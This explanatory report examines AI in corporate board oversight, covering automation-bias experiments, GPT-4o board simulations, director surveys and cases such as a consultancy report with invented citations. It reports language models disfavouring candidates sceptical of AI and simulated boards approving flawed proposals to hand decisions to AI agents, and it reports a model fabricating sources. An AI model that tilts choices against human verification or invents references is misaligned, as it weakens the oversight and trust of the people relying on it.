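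The financial loss is clearest in Study 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment rule. Without AI, people answered 27% of the questions correctly and 32% wrongly, which would lose them about 3 cents over six questions. With AI, they answered 16% correctly and 76% wrongly, which would lose them about 36 cents, whereas writing "I don't know" six times would have lost them nothing.

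The risk of losing money helped somewhat. Participants who faced it asked for AI advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those who didn't, and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money on people's willingness to decline, but found no sign of this. Money and AI had separate effects, and AI's was much larger. Marcoccia and colleagues also describe earlier experiments by Shaw and Nave (2026), in which people who consulted an AI that the researchers had secretly made unreliable also became less accurate and more confident. Neither payment nor time pressure removed that effect.

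Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants' reliance on the AI can't be sensible delegation because its advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants didn't know that. Someone whose usual AI tool answers most factual questions correctly has some reason to trust one about a film, and to feel 76% confident. The researchers also checked three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which often answered the easier questions correctly but all failed the hardest. It remains untested whether people stop answering "I don't know" as readily when the AI's advice is mostly right. The experiments do show how trusting the AI can mislead people when it is wrong and nothing signals the error.

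It is unclear how much of this applies to a finance department. Online participants answering film questions for small payments have little reason to look anything up, and the researchers did not record whether they did. A finance chief risks her reputation and possibly a lawsuit. Marcoccia and colleagues also cite older research in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced their over-reliance on automated aids. But the participants knew before answering how their pay would be determined, whereas executives can wait years to learn whether anyone will hold them responsible for a forecast.

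If the effect carries over, it strengthens the earlier doubt about Ferreira and Li's model, in which a chief executive always knows when she needs help.

### Judging people by what they write

Directors also use a board paper as evidence about its author. A clear, detailed investment case suggests that somebody competent has thought about the acquisition, because such a paper used to be hard to write otherwise. Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernandez-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright tested how far AI weakens this inference in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, first circulated in 2024.

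More than 1,100 job candidates and entrepreneurs wrote applications and pitches for the experiments, according to Columbia Business School. Each wrote two in their own field and two in a field they didn't know, using ChatGPT for one of each pair. More than 800 evaluators, including experienced hiring managers and investors, then tried to tell the experts from the non-experts. The evaluators' accuracy fell by 4% to 9% when the writers had used ChatGPT.

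The reason is that weaker performers gain more from the tool. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, consultants who had scored in the lower half of an initial test improved by 31% with GPT-4, and those in the upper half by 11%. Suppose a weak analyst's papers would score 4 out of 10 and a strong analyst's 6. With those improvements, they would score about 5.2 and 6.7, and the gap would shrink from 2 points to about 1.4. Both papers would be better, but the reader would have a harder time telling which analyst knows the business.

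The gap could also widen if experts used the tool to express knowledge that others don't have. Cowgill and colleagues include this possibility in their theory, and they found some settings in which ChatGPT made evaluators more accurate. The average loss of accuracy was modest, so evaluators could still learn something about writers from their writing.

The evaluators judged people as they always had, from what those people had written. They weren't taking advice from a machine, so automation bias played no part in this result. A director can make the same mistake without ever using AI, so a rule that covers only directors' own use of AI would not prevent it.

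### Tasks on which AI does better

In other experiments, people would have done better to follow the AI. NYU Stern's *Can AI Outperform Humans at Strategic Decision-Making?* describes a forecasting tournament by Aticus Peterson, Felipe Csaszar and Daniel Wilde, in which leading AI models were significantly better than experienced people at predicting which new ventures would succeed. The results were not yet known when the forecasts were made, so the models could not have found them in their training data.

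Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott (2025), in *Finding Talent in the Age of AI*, put GPT-4 into an organisation's teacher recruitment process. Fully automating the screening raised hiring success by about 11 percentage points, or 73%, which implies a rise from about 15% to 26%. Someone who regularly overruled that system to show independence would have made the hiring worse.

Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024) reports a more mixed result from a simulation of the car industry. AI models beat the human participants on profit and market share but coped badly with unpredictable events. Much of an acquisition plan is ordinary calculation, but its success can depend on an unpredictable event, such as a single customer leaving.

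These experiments show that distrusting everything a machine produces is bad advice for directors. The harm from automation bias depends on how good the system is at the particular task, and few companies have made enough acquisitions to judge that from their own record. The organisation using the system in these experiments also wanted the right answer, but a chief executive set on an acquisition may not.

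### Boards made of GPT-4o

In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to simulate human boards. Their results also provide evidence on how much an AI system's instructions would matter if it reviewed the plan for the board.

Mao and colleagues began with hiring. They took 566 real résumés and had a model rewrite the introductions so that the same candidate sounded trusting, neutral or sceptical about AI, or didn't mention AI at all. Seven models from 2024 and 2025 then chose between versions. Every model disadvantaged the sceptical candidate, even though that candidate wrote constructively about verification and human oversight. GPT-4o preferred the trusting version to the sceptical one by a net margin of 81 percentage points. These preferences were limited compared with the effect of real differences in qualifications, but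 the researchers suspected that companies screening applicants with AI could gradually fill their decision-making bodies with people who trust it. They built the simulated boards to see what would happen if they did.

A language model wrote short proposals in fields such as finance, healthcare and human resources. Some were sound, and the rest were persuasive but contained one fatal flaw that a reader could find in the text, such as a calculation that didn't add up, a breach of regulations, or unlimited permission for something unsafe. A second model checked that each flaw was present. An "AI Strategic Advisor" then wrote one analysis of each proposal, which every board received. Each simulated director rated the proposal's feasibility, risk and strategic fit, and the board decided by majority vote.

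All the members of a board shared one attitude to AI, which the researchers set with a short instruction. The same proposals went to all four boards:

| Attitude in the instruction | Sound proposals approved | Flawed proposals approved | Change in flawed approvals under an "AI-generated" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts AI | 97.5% | 86.5% | 0 points |
| Neutral, uses AI pragmatically | 100% | 77.0% | −2.7 points |
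| Doesn't mention AI | 97.5% | 51.4% | −5.5 points |
| Sceptical, stresses verification | 97.5% | 14.9% | −13.5 points |

The sceptical board rejected most of the flawed proposals and almost none of the good ones. The neutral board, whose instructions stressed traceability and accountable execution, still approved more than three-quarters of the flawed proposals. At least for GPT-4o, general language about accountability apparently had little effect compared with an instruction to verify.

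To test the effect of the label, Mao and colleagues presented the same text once as AI-generated and once as written by a person. The pool contained 154 proposals, and the published percentages are consistent with 77 different texts, each counted twice. If so, the sceptical board approved 8 of 37 flawed texts when they were labelled as human-written and 3 of the 37 when they were labelled as AI-generated. It rejected only two sound proposals, both with the AI label. The label made the sceptical board more careful but had no effect on the trusting one, so a company that labels its AI-written papers could be warning only directors who are already careful.

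The trusting and neutral boards approved flawed proposals more often when the proposals would have transferred executive decisions to AI agents than when they concerned ordinary operations. The difference was 27.8 percentage points for the trusting board and 36.4 points for the neutral board. Judging from the percentages, the trusting board approved every flawed proposal to transfer decisions to AI.

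Every board had the same adviser, so differences between boards come from their instructions and not from different briefings. But this also means the experiment can't show how much the adviser's analysis contributed. The trusting boards may have relied on the adviser regardless of who was said to have written the proposal, which would explain why they approved so many flawed proposals and ignored the label. Testing boards without an adviser would help settle this.

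The simulation is weak evidence about human directors. Its directors were copies of one model following one instruction, whereas real boards contain people who disagree, remember earlier deals and worry about their own liability. The large gap between boards is also partly due to the design, because the sceptical directors had instructions that stressed verification and then verified more. Mao and colleagues treat their agents as tools for comparison and don't claim that the agents behave like people.

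The results are more directly useful to a company that has an AI system review board papers. They suggest that a reviewer given the wrong instruction can approve nearly everything, and that a stricter instruction need not block good proposals. However, the sound proposals were probably easy to accept, since the researchers wrote suitable safeguards into them. Every flaw was also visible in the text. In the acquisition case, the sceptical board could have caught a wrong discount calculation printed in the paper, but it could not have found a contract that the paper never mentioned.

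### Six human boards and one AI board

In *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?* (Harvard Business Review, November 2025), Yakubovich, Shekshnia and colleagues at the Wharton School and INSEAD compared six boards of real executives with one board of AI agents. All seven boards discussed the same business case. According to INSEAD's abstract, which doesn't name the underlying models, the agents spoke to each other without human direction and kept a shared structured memory.

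Each board had the same agenda. Stern (2026), in *Aye, robot*, explains that the meeting lasted two hours and that the researchers kept a transcript. The human boards assessed themselves afterwards, and independent human experts and AI systems rated all seven. They used eight criteria:

- decision quality
- how practical the decisions were to implement
- collective learning
- directors' participation
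- use of facts
- a fair and inclusive process
- depth of exploration
- the chair's performance

The AI board did better on almost all of them. Its members cited figures from the documents, reconciled discrepancies during the discussion and ended with clear resolutions and next steps. The human boards wandered between options and showed what assessors called "limited engagement with the pre-read". The AI board was weak on the informal and personal side of governance, such as building trust.

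The complaint about reading is believable, given how little time directors spend on their board packs. Software has an obvious advantage here, because the agents processed the documents instantly and could quote any page. A shorter pack might have helped the human directors narrow that gap.

The ratings don't show that the AI board made the better decision. The assessors judged how the boards discussed and formulated their decisions, and the case had no later outcome to test those decisions against. "Decision quality" therefore partly measured clarity. A firm resolution to buy the target for 1,800m would have scored well on clarity whether or not the largest customer was about to leave. A board that kept returning to the growth rate might have looked indecisive even if it had a good reason to do so.

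The AI assessors may also have favoured the AI board because a language model wrote its text. Mao and colleagues cite several studies in which language models preferred text written by language models. The human experts also favoured the AI board, so this preference can't be the whole explanation, but polished transcripts could have influenced them as well. The experiment used only one AI board and one case, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary with another system or subject.

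Yakubovich and colleagues don't expect AI boards to replace human ones. They recommend using AI boards to rehearse a discussion, test options and find blind spots. Yakubovich told Stern that he doesn't see when people will be sure that AI can act without major mistakes, and that a single mistake can escalate quickly.

### The missing test on directors

The clearest finding shared by the experiments on people is that users become less accurate when the AI is wrong. Researchers who also measured confidence, among the managers and the online participants, found that it rose as accuracy fell. Directors therefore shouldn't treat an executive's confidence in an AI-prepared forecast as a sign that she has checked it.

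Researchers know much less about what makes people check AI analysis. Having money at stake only partly helped the online participants, and a short introduction to prompting did not protect the consultants from errors.

None of these experiments gave real directors a real AI-prepared financial plan. Stadler and Reeves (2025), in *When AI Gets a Board Seat*, point out that executives outside the laboratory face shifting problems, often with insufficient or inaccurate data. To test directors fairly, researchers would have to give them a full board pack and the few hours they normally get to read it. They could plant a different error in each version of the plan, such as a wrong formula, an unsupported growth rate or a missing customer contract. Some directors would read with AI and some without. The researchers would then record the directors' questions as well as their votes, because a director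 who asks about the largest customers has begun to find a problem that the plan doesn't mention.

Such a test should also vary what directors know about the paper's origin. The managers, consultants and online participants all knew their advice came from an AI and could have discounted it. Directors who don't know that a model produced the finance chief's forecast might trust it as much as they trust her.

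## What surveys and reported cases show about boardroom practice

Without such an experiment, the evidence on real directors comes from surveys, interviews and a few public mistakes. Most of the surveys measure how many people use AI, which is easier to ask about than whether anyone checked its output. Even for AI use, the headline figures range from 8% to 92%.

### Who uses AI, and who would know

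Reported AI use is highest when directors describe their own habits. *Board AI use rises* (Nolen, 2026) reports that 82% of 104 surveyed directors of American public companies had used generative AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 66% in September 2025. The software vendor Diligent and the magazine Corporate Board Member conducted the survey. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) puts the figure for directors at 92%, up from 69% in 2025. OnBoard, also a software vendor, surveyed 531 people in several governance roles but doesn't state how many were directors.

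The figures are much lower for the board as a body. In PwC's 2025 survey of 556 directors, cited in its *Board effectiveness* (2026), 35% said their board used AI in its oversight role. In Nasdaq's *Global Governance Pulse* (2026), only 8% of 701 respondents, most of them board members, said their board used AI tools that the organisation had approved. Another 46% said their board was evaluating such tools.

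Growing use explains part of the difference, since the PwC and Nasdaq answers date from 2025. But Diligent's earlier figure of 66% dates from about the same time as PwC's 35%, so the wording of the survey questions probably matters a lot. A director who asks ChatGPT about a competitor before a meeting has used AI for board work, but may not think of this as the board using AI for oversight.

Company secretaries often don't know whether directors use AI for board meetings. Deloitte and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed 92 public and 14 private companies, with answers mainly from secretaries and in-house lawyers. At the public companies, 71% of respondents didn't know whether directors had used AI for meetings in the past six months (85% at mid-sized companies and 62% at large ones). Only 6% of companies monitor or audit company-issued devices or accounts to manage the risk of unapproved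 tools, and such monitoring wouldn't cover a director's private laptop. The survey also found that 47% of the companies do not expressly support AI in board work. A lack of express support is not a ban, but it gives directors little reason to mention what they use.

All of these figures could describe the same boards. On a board of ten, eight directors might use ChatGPT at home to prepare, although the company has approved no tool and nobody has told the company secretary. A survey of the directors would record 80% use, Nasdaq's survey would count the board as having no approved tool, and the secretary would tell Deloitte that she didn't know.

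Directors who use AI may also be more likely to answer surveys about it. Lang, Lien and Timmermans (2026), in *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom*, estimate that their invitation reached about 70,000 people through board associations, software customers and LinkedIn groups. They received 777 usable responses, or about 1%. Of those who answered the question on adoption, 73% had at least tried AI in board work, including 16% who had only experimented with it. More than half of respondents used AI every day, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper bound for Norwegian directors. The same self-selection may inflate the American figures. Diligent's 82% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points even if its 104 directors were a random sample.

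In *Board decision-making under pressure as AI forces leaders into higher-stakes choices*, Pantelides (2026) reports that 84% of 405 non-executive directors, chief executives and finance chiefs said their boards had discussed which decisions should stay human-led. She doesn't measure AI use, but news reports made the findings sound more like adoption. In TechRepublic's *AI in the Boardroom*, Chandler (2026) describes 49% of the respondents as having reached the "implementation stage", although he also says they were still discussing what to delegate.

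| Survey | Who answered | What the question covered | Result | Organisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OnBoard | Directors, number not stated | Own use, past six months | 92% | Board-software vendor |
| Nolen | 104 US directors | Own use, past six months | 82% | Board-software vendor and magazine |
| Lang and colleagues | 717 Norwegian board members | Own use, including experiments | 73% | Business school and board-software vendor |
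| PwC | 556 directors | The board's use in oversight | 35% | Professional-services firm |
| Nasdaq | 701 people, 73% board members | The board's use of approved tools | 8% | Seller of board software |
| Deloitte | 73 public-company respondents, mainly secretaries and lawyers | Directors' use for meetings | 71% don't know | Professional-services firm and governance society |
| Pantelides | 405 directors and executives | Whether the board had discussed which decisions stay human-led | 84% | Board-software vendor |

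Most of the survey organisers sell something to boards. The finding that directors put confidential papers into consumer tools without any rules helps a software vendor make sales, and OnBoard ends its report by presenting its own product as the solution. This is a reason to be careful with the vendors' explanations, though their usage figures may still be right. The Norwegian business school's figure is not far below Diligent's. OnBoard calls a written AI policy the cleanest predictor of board effectiveness in its data, because 88% of respondents whose boards enforce one said their board had become more effective over the past year, compared with 55% where there was no policy. Only 32 respondents had an enforced policy, and all of them were rating their own boards. OnBoard says that such boards are more likely to be corporate and either larger or better resourced, which could explain the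 difference.

PwC reports that 99% of executives think boards should use AI in oversight, but this figure also needs to be read with care. PwC asked 522 executives in which ways their board could "best leverage AI". This wording prompts people to choose a use, even if they have doubts about all of them.

### Mostly a reading aid

Surveys suggest that roughly three to five in ten responding directors now read at least some board papers in a form condensed by AI. In Nolen's survey, about 30% had used AI to summarise the board pack. Lang and colleagues report 40% among Norwegian directors who use AI, or about 29% once non-users are included. OnBoard reports 54% among directors who use AI, or about half of all the directors it surveyed.

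Fewer use AI to analyse figures. In Norway, 24% of users, or about one in six of all respondents, had AI analyse financial reports, and 19% of users used it for strategic scenario planning. In PwC's survey, 12% of directors said their boards used AI to evaluate the company's performance metrics. In Deloitte's survey, 9% of large companies and 9% of mid-sized ones reported using AI in scenario analysis or stress testing, which works out to three large companies and two mid-sized ones. More companies may use AI this way without the secretary knowing.

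Among the Norwegian users, 79% said AI saved them time preparing, 30% said it helped them ask questions in meetings, and 18% said it improved their analysis of financial data. Jørgensen hoped AI would give directors analytical capabilities of their own, but so far only a minority report that kind of benefit. In the acquisition case, the time a director saves on reading helps oversight only if she spends it testing the growth rate or calling the sales director. None of these surveys measured what directors did with the time they saved.

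Only 8% of the public companies in Deloitte's survey, or about six of 72, expected human review, source validation or accuracy checks when directors use AI. The figure for private companies was 18%, but that is only two of the 11 that answered. Half of the public companies had no board-specific policy or guidance on AI. Nolen reports a similar result among directors, 54% of whom said their company had no AI guidance for them.

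It is also unclear how much confidential material directors give to these systems. In Nolen's survey, 49% had heard of board members using public or consumer tools for board work, but 96% knew of no case of board materials being entered into an unapproved tool. Both can be true, because a director can research a competitor in ChatGPT without uploading board papers. But directors who upload papers are unlikely to tell their colleagues. When Lang and colleagues asked people about their own behaviour, 18% said they actively shared financial information with AI tools.

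### How much of the board pack does AI write?

How often AI prepares the plan matters more for the checks on management than how often directors use AI to summarise it, but the surveys measure AI's role in preparation poorly. Some comments in Deloitte's survey suggest that respondents who reported AI use by the board were describing staff who used it to prepare board materials. Governance Intelligence's figure of 10% is no more helpful, because it also counts companies that use AI only to take minutes.

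OnBoard's data have a related problem, because the survey of directors may have accidentally included some use of AI by management. Of the directors who use AI, 35% use it for presentations or executive reports, and 33% use it to anticipate the board's questions and prepare responses. These are normally tasks for the people who present to a board. OnBoard explains that on small nonprofit boards the same person is sometimes director, administrator and executive. But the share who prepare for the board's questions is even higher among commercial directors, at 39%, and some of them may be executives with a board seat.

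The nearest figure for the acquisition case comes from a March 2026 survey of 1,000 dealmakers. Sherpany's *The board decision gap* reports that half of them regularly used AI in due diligence, the investigation of a target before the purchase. Datasite, which sells software for handling deal documents, commissioned the survey, and Sherpany, which sells board software, contributed to it. If the figure is roughly right, many boards already approve acquisitions on papers that rest partly on AI work. However, due diligence covers many tasks. A system that searches 4,000 contracts for renewal dates might have found the one missing from the acquisition plan, but one that proposes a growth rate might have hidden the need to look for it.

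A useful survey of finance departments would ask about one specific document, such as the last budget or investment case sent to the board. It would ask which assumptions an AI system had proposed, which of those a person had changed, and whether the directors knew. General questions about whether the department "uses AI" would not distinguish a tool that matches invoices from one that writes forecasts.

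Some executives are also experimenting with digital replicas of colleagues to rehearse difficult boardroom discussions, according to Brian Stafford, who runs Diligent (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Rehearsal can be valuable if a finance chief discovers that she can't explain the growth rate and then finds the explanation. It can also simply give her a better-sounding answer to the directors' questions.

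### A chair who tested an acquisition

Between June and September 2024, researchers at the business school INSEAD spoke with more than 50 board chairs, vice chairs and committee heads from large companies such as Nestlé, Novo Nordisk and Shell. Very few had made AI part of their board work, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*.

An Austrian chair, whom the article calls Gerhard, asked a language model to simulate scenarios for an acquisition his board was considering. The exercise helped the board decide that the deal was too risky. Since then, management has routinely included scenario analysis in its proposals.

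A board could do something similar with the 1,800m purchase. At 1% growth instead of 2% or 3%, the target would be worth about 1,429m, or 371m less than the price. Directors could then ask how likely such slow growth is and what would cause it, which might lead them to the customer contract. A spreadsheet could do the calculation, so the AI probably helps mainly by making the exercise quick enough that somebody actually does it. Directors often endorse scenario planning but skip it for lack of time, according to the INSEAD research.

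The example can't show that Gerhard's board made the right decision, because the deal never happened. It is also uncertain how long the benefit will last. If management now produces its scenarios with the same kind of model, directors may again receive a finished analysis that nobody at the company has thought through. They would have to vary the assumptions themselves to regain the benefit.

Other chairs in the article used AI to review conclusions they had already reached. A Finnish chair had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy retreat, and its recommendations matched the board's, which made the board more confident. A Dutch chair had Claude 3.7 Sonnet re-examine four conclusions. The model confirmed three, and the board debated the fourth in more depth. The disagreement was more useful than the agreement because a model given mainly the board's reasoning has little basis for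 rejecting it.

One participant asked how AI could make a board more independent of management if it learned only from management's data. The INSEAD Knowledge article illustrates the problem with a company whose board approved a health and safety plan based on surveys that covered employees but not contractors. Incidents fell among employees but rose at the contractors' sites. The article doesn't say that AI prepared the plan, but an AI summary of the surveys would have had the same gap.

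These accounts show what a motivated chair can do, but not how often it works. They are mostly success stories told by the people who had the idea, and INSEAD sells a course on AI for boards. The Dutch example must be later than the 2024 interviews, since it involves Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025.

Birchall reports a more adversarial use, citing Stafford: a director at a company that often buys others has AI argue against every deal. The board then hears the case against each purchase without anyone having to confront the chief executive. But because the AI argues against good and bad deals alike, the board can't infer from an objection that a deal is bad. Directors have to judge whether each objection is serious, and for that they need someone who knows the target.

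### AI systems with a board role

A few organisations have given AI a formal place on the board. Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, appointed a system called SKAI as a voting board member in 2025. Birchall reports that the fund's chief executive says SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator says the appointment breaches national law, and the fund now describes it as a pilot. For oversight, which papers SKAI receives and whether it can ask for others matter more than its vote, which has been the focus of public attention.

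The International Holding Company in the United Arab Emirates appointed an AI system, Aiden Insight, as a virtual board observer in 2024. According to INSEAD Knowledge, the system analyses board discussions in real time and has no vote, but the minutes record what it tells the directors.

In April 2026, Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent for boardroom work. Birchall, citing The Times, writes that executives and directors use the agent to plan agendas, analyse material before meetings and reduce human bias. Chandler identifies the agent as a Board Intelligence product that mainly analyses and summarises documents.

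A shared tool is easier to secure and supervise than a dozen private ChatGPT accounts. But if executives refine a paper with the same system that later summarises it for directors, they can see in advance what the system will pick out and rewrite the paper until the summary reads well. Nothing in the reports suggests that this has happened at Lloyds. A bank could guard against this by having directors use a different model, or by giving their version access to documents that executives didn't choose.

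### Invented references in a government report

The best-known case of public errors in AI-assisted advice is a report that Deloitte's Australian firm wrote for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, which published it in July 2025. The department had agreed to pay about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the system that automatically penalises welfare recipients who don't meet their obligations. Christopher Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited a book he had never heard of, attributed to a professor at his university but outside her field. The book didn't exist, and Rudge found about twenty errors in the report, including citations of non-existent academic work and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment. He alerted the press.

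Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. In the corrected version, published in October, Deloitte disclosed that the team had used a language model from OpenAI. It did not publicly say that the model had caused the errors, although invented references are a typical mistake of such models. The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed.

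Two organisations therefore had the chance to check the references before publication, and neither caught the errors. Rudge caught them because he knew the field and the document was public. A board pack has no such outside reader. Its sources may also be internal, so only someone with access to the company's records can find out that a "customer retention study" in an acquisition plan doesn't exist, whereas anyone can look for a book in a library catalogue. An unsupported growth rate is even harder to catch because it can appear without a reference. Publicly known AI errors will therefore include many false citations and few bad assumptions, regardless of which is more common in practice.

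If the recommendations stay the same without the invented sources, as the department's defence holds, then either other evidence supported them or the sources were included only for appearance. Directors can apply the same test when management withdraws a source from an investment case. If no figure changes, the figures did not depend on that source.

### More than 1,400 cancelled grants

In an American case, officials acted on AI output that they had apparently not reviewed. *When “The Devil Made Me Do It” Is Not a Defense*, a summary by the law firm Sidley, describes a 7 May 2026 ruling by a federal court in New York. The government had terminated more than 1,400 National Endowment for the Humanities grants because they supposedly related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Staff had pasted grant descriptions into ChatGPT and asked whether each grant related "at all" to DEI. The answer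 had to begin with yes or no and stay under 120 characters.

The staff didn't define DEI for the model, didn't know how it interpreted the term, and didn't read the grant applications. ChatGPT classified a very large number of the grants as related to DEI, including a study on whaling. The court found no evidence that anyone had meaningfully reviewed the model's reasons before adopting them. It ruled against the government without a trial and rejected the argument that ChatGPT was responsible for any unconstitutional selection.

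The wording of the question probably caused much of the problem. Almost any humanities project relates to diversity if the standard is "at all". A finance department could do the same thing by asking a model whether there is any reason to expect the target to grow faster than 2%. There nearly always is, and the model would supply one without making a factual error. Directors who see only the answer can't tell how weak a reason the question allowed, so they also need to see the question.

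The court also noted that there was no example of a person disagreeing with the model's reasoning and deciding differently. This is a useful sign that nobody is really reviewing the model's answers. If a system is right 98% of the time, someone who carefully checks 1,400 of its answers should disagree with about 28 of them. A board can ask its finance chief how many of the system's assumptions in AI-prepared plans her team changed over the past year. Zero would be a worrying answer, although a team that expects the question could make a few token changes.

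The details came out because the organisations affected by the cancellations sued. The government at first did not hand over some of the material, including records of how staff had used ChatGPT. When these records arrived, they confirmed that the court had received misrepresentations. Prompts and outputs then became central evidence of how the officials had made their decisions. The case rested on constitutional law that doesn't bind a private company's board, so it isn't a precedent for directors' duties. But it is an unusually well-documented example of how an unreviewed classification can become an official decision.

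### Why a company's mistakes would stay private

Both mistakes happened in work for governments. The surveys, interviews and rulings described so far contain no confirmed case of a company board approving a budget, acquisition or filing that turned out to rest on a serious AI error. This is weak evidence of how often such approvals happen.

Board packs are confidential, and the Star casino's became public only because a regulator sued. If an analyst finds an invented figure before the meeting, she corrects it and nobody outside the company hears about it. If nobody finds it, the consequences may take years to appear and will look like bad luck. Suppose the board buys the target for 1,800m on a forecast of 3% growth that a model produced without evidence, and sales then grow by 2%. Because acquisitions often disappoint, the shortfall would not seem unusual. To trace it to the model, someone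 would need the original forecast, a record of where the growth rate came from and a reason to look. Management, the directors who approved the deal and any advisers who worked on it would have reasons not to publish what they found.

Cases are lost at each step, and the losses multiply. Imagine that 1,000 companies approve a plan containing a serious AI error. If one in ten discovers the error, one in ten of those traces it to the AI system, and one in ten of those cases becomes public, the public will hear of one company. These rates are invented, but similar ones would produce almost no public cases even if the errors were common. There would also be few public cases if finance departments were catching nearly all the errors, so outsiders can't tell from the number of scandals which is happening.

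## How AI-prepared disclosure and records change shareholder scrutiny

Shareholders are less likely than directors to notice an AI error in a plan because they never receive the plan. If the company buys the target for 1,800m and growth disappoints, shareholders can still compare the published results with management's promises, question management, vote against directors, inspect certain records, or sue. Each of these requires someone to analyse documents. Investors and financial analysts do most of the reading and questioning, proxy advisers have long done much of the analysis behind votes, and lawyers and judges examine the records in inspections and lawsuits. AI can now do part of this work, and companies can use it to prepare the documents all these people depend on.

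### Companies that write for machines

American listed companies file annual and quarterly reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and investors were processing these reports with software long before ChatGPT. Automated downloads of the reports rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, according to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020).

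Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, studied how companies responded to having their filings read by software. They classified an internet address as a machine if it downloaded the filings of more than 50 companies in a day. Half of the ten heaviest downloaders were hedge funds known for quantitative trading. In about 325,000 filings from 2004 to 2016, companies that could expect more machine downloads wrote reports that were easier for software to process, for example with tables that a program could extract. A one-standard-deviation increase in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.18 to 0.24 standard deviations in machine readability. Downloads by other readers showed no such relationship.

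Companies also changed their wording. In 2011 the finance researchers Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context, and it soon became a standard tool for measuring the tone of company reports. Companies with many machine readers then began to avoid those words, but not words that only an older, general-purpose dictionary classed as negative. The words that declined most included "restructuring", "termination" and "restatement". An increase of one standard deviation in machine downloads reduced negative words by about one per thousand, or 5% of the average. A human reader would hardly notice this, but it suggests that companies adjust their reports once they know how a machine scores them. The published version, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), also tests for the same effect using the 2018 release of BERT, an early language model.

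Investors with the software gained an advantage over those without it. When machine downloads were one standard deviation higher, the first trade that proved profitable within 15 minutes came 13 to 22 seconds sooner. The gap between buying and selling prices widened by 14 basis points, about 19% of its median, which Cao and colleagues interpret as a sign that investors were more unequally informed.

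### Shorter reports for busy investors

Language models made company disclosures easier for ordinary investors to read. In *Bloated Disclosures*, Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev (2023) used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarise about a fifth of management discussion and analysis sections and earnings call transcripts from 2009 to 2020. Management discussion and analysis is the part of a report in which management explains the results. On an earnings call, executives present those results and answer analysts' questions. The summaries averaged 25% of the length of the original discussions and 30% of the length of the transcripts.

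The summaries were more positive than the originals when the news was good and more negative when it was bad. Their tone also explained the share-price reaction better than the tone of the originals did. Kim and colleagues used the proportion of text that the model removed as a measure of "bloat". Bloat was higher when companies reported losses, which fits the idea that managers use extra words to obscure bad news, although a loss may also take more explaining. Among Disney's calls, bloat was highest in November 2022, two weeks before the company dismissed its chief executive. The summary of that call left out his family trip to Disneyland and kept the losses in the streaming business.

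This is good evidence that even an early model could identify whether the news was good or bad, but it is little evidence that summaries keep individual facts. A summary could drop a sentence about a large customer's contract and still match the market's overall reaction, especially if most investors missed the sentence too.

Many institutional investors now use AI routinely to review company disclosures. *How Investors Are Using AI to Review Your Disclosures* (Dunshee, 2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 100 institutional investors by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. Of the 100, 41 used AI on company filings all the time or often, and 14 never did. About 60% regularly used it on earnings calls. Asked how they used it on filings, 48% said they looked for inconsistencies between the text and the figures, and 47% said they compared filings over time.

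Comparing reports over time would help most with the acquisition. An investor could have a system list every promise in the announcement and search the next eight quarterly reports for the outcome of each. It might find that the company stopped reporting the target's sales separately after the third quarter, which nobody would notice from a single report.

### Scripts and answers on earnings calls

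Nobody knows exactly how much of this disclosure AI writes. CommPRO's *How Disclosure Language Influences Retail Investor Attention*, an article adapted from a student project, cites an estimate of up to 4.5% of new content in 2024. Journalists at Barron's counted a sentence pattern typical of chatbots, "not just X, it's Y", in 208 documents from large American companies in 2025, up from 49 in 2023. Fortune (2026) reports that Citizens Financial Group and Synopsys confirmed that their communications teams use AI assistance. But Schwab said a person wrote its example, and the pattern was already a cliché before chatbots used it.

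*The Influence of AI-Like Text on Responses To Disclosure* (Irons, 2025) applied two commercial AI detectors to earnings calls from before and after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. AI-like text became significantly more common in executives' prepared remarks, but not in their answers to questions. AI-like text was more positive and less uncertain than other text, and more common at smaller and younger companies. Share prices also responded less to its tone.

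The weaker response might mean that investors discount polished language, or it might reflect other differences between the companies or mistakes by the detectors. Either way, answers to questions have become more useful relative to the script. An analyst who asks which customers the target's growth depends on learns something if the finance chief hesitates, even if her prepared statement was faultless. This advantage will shrink if executives rehearse their answers with AI, as some reportedly do before board meetings.

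### Voting without a proxy adviser

Large asset managers face thousands of shareholder votes a year. Nearly all of them adopted a policy of voting at every meeting, according to *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (Daly, 2026), a speech by the head of the SEC's investment management division. This created a market for proxy advisers, which first sold research and later handled the whole voting process. Two firms, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, hold an estimated 90% of that market (Adams, 2026, *A Turning Point For Proxy Advisors*).

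In January 2026, JPMorgan's asset-management business, which manages more than $7 trillion, announced that it would stop using proxy advisers for American votes. It is replacing them with an internal AI tool, Proxy IQ, which gathers and analyses data from more than 3,000 annual meetings. The Business Times' *JPMorgan replaces proxy advisers with AI for voting US shares* explains that the bank had already said it was removing the advisers' recommendations from its systems, so the new step only ended their vote-management services.

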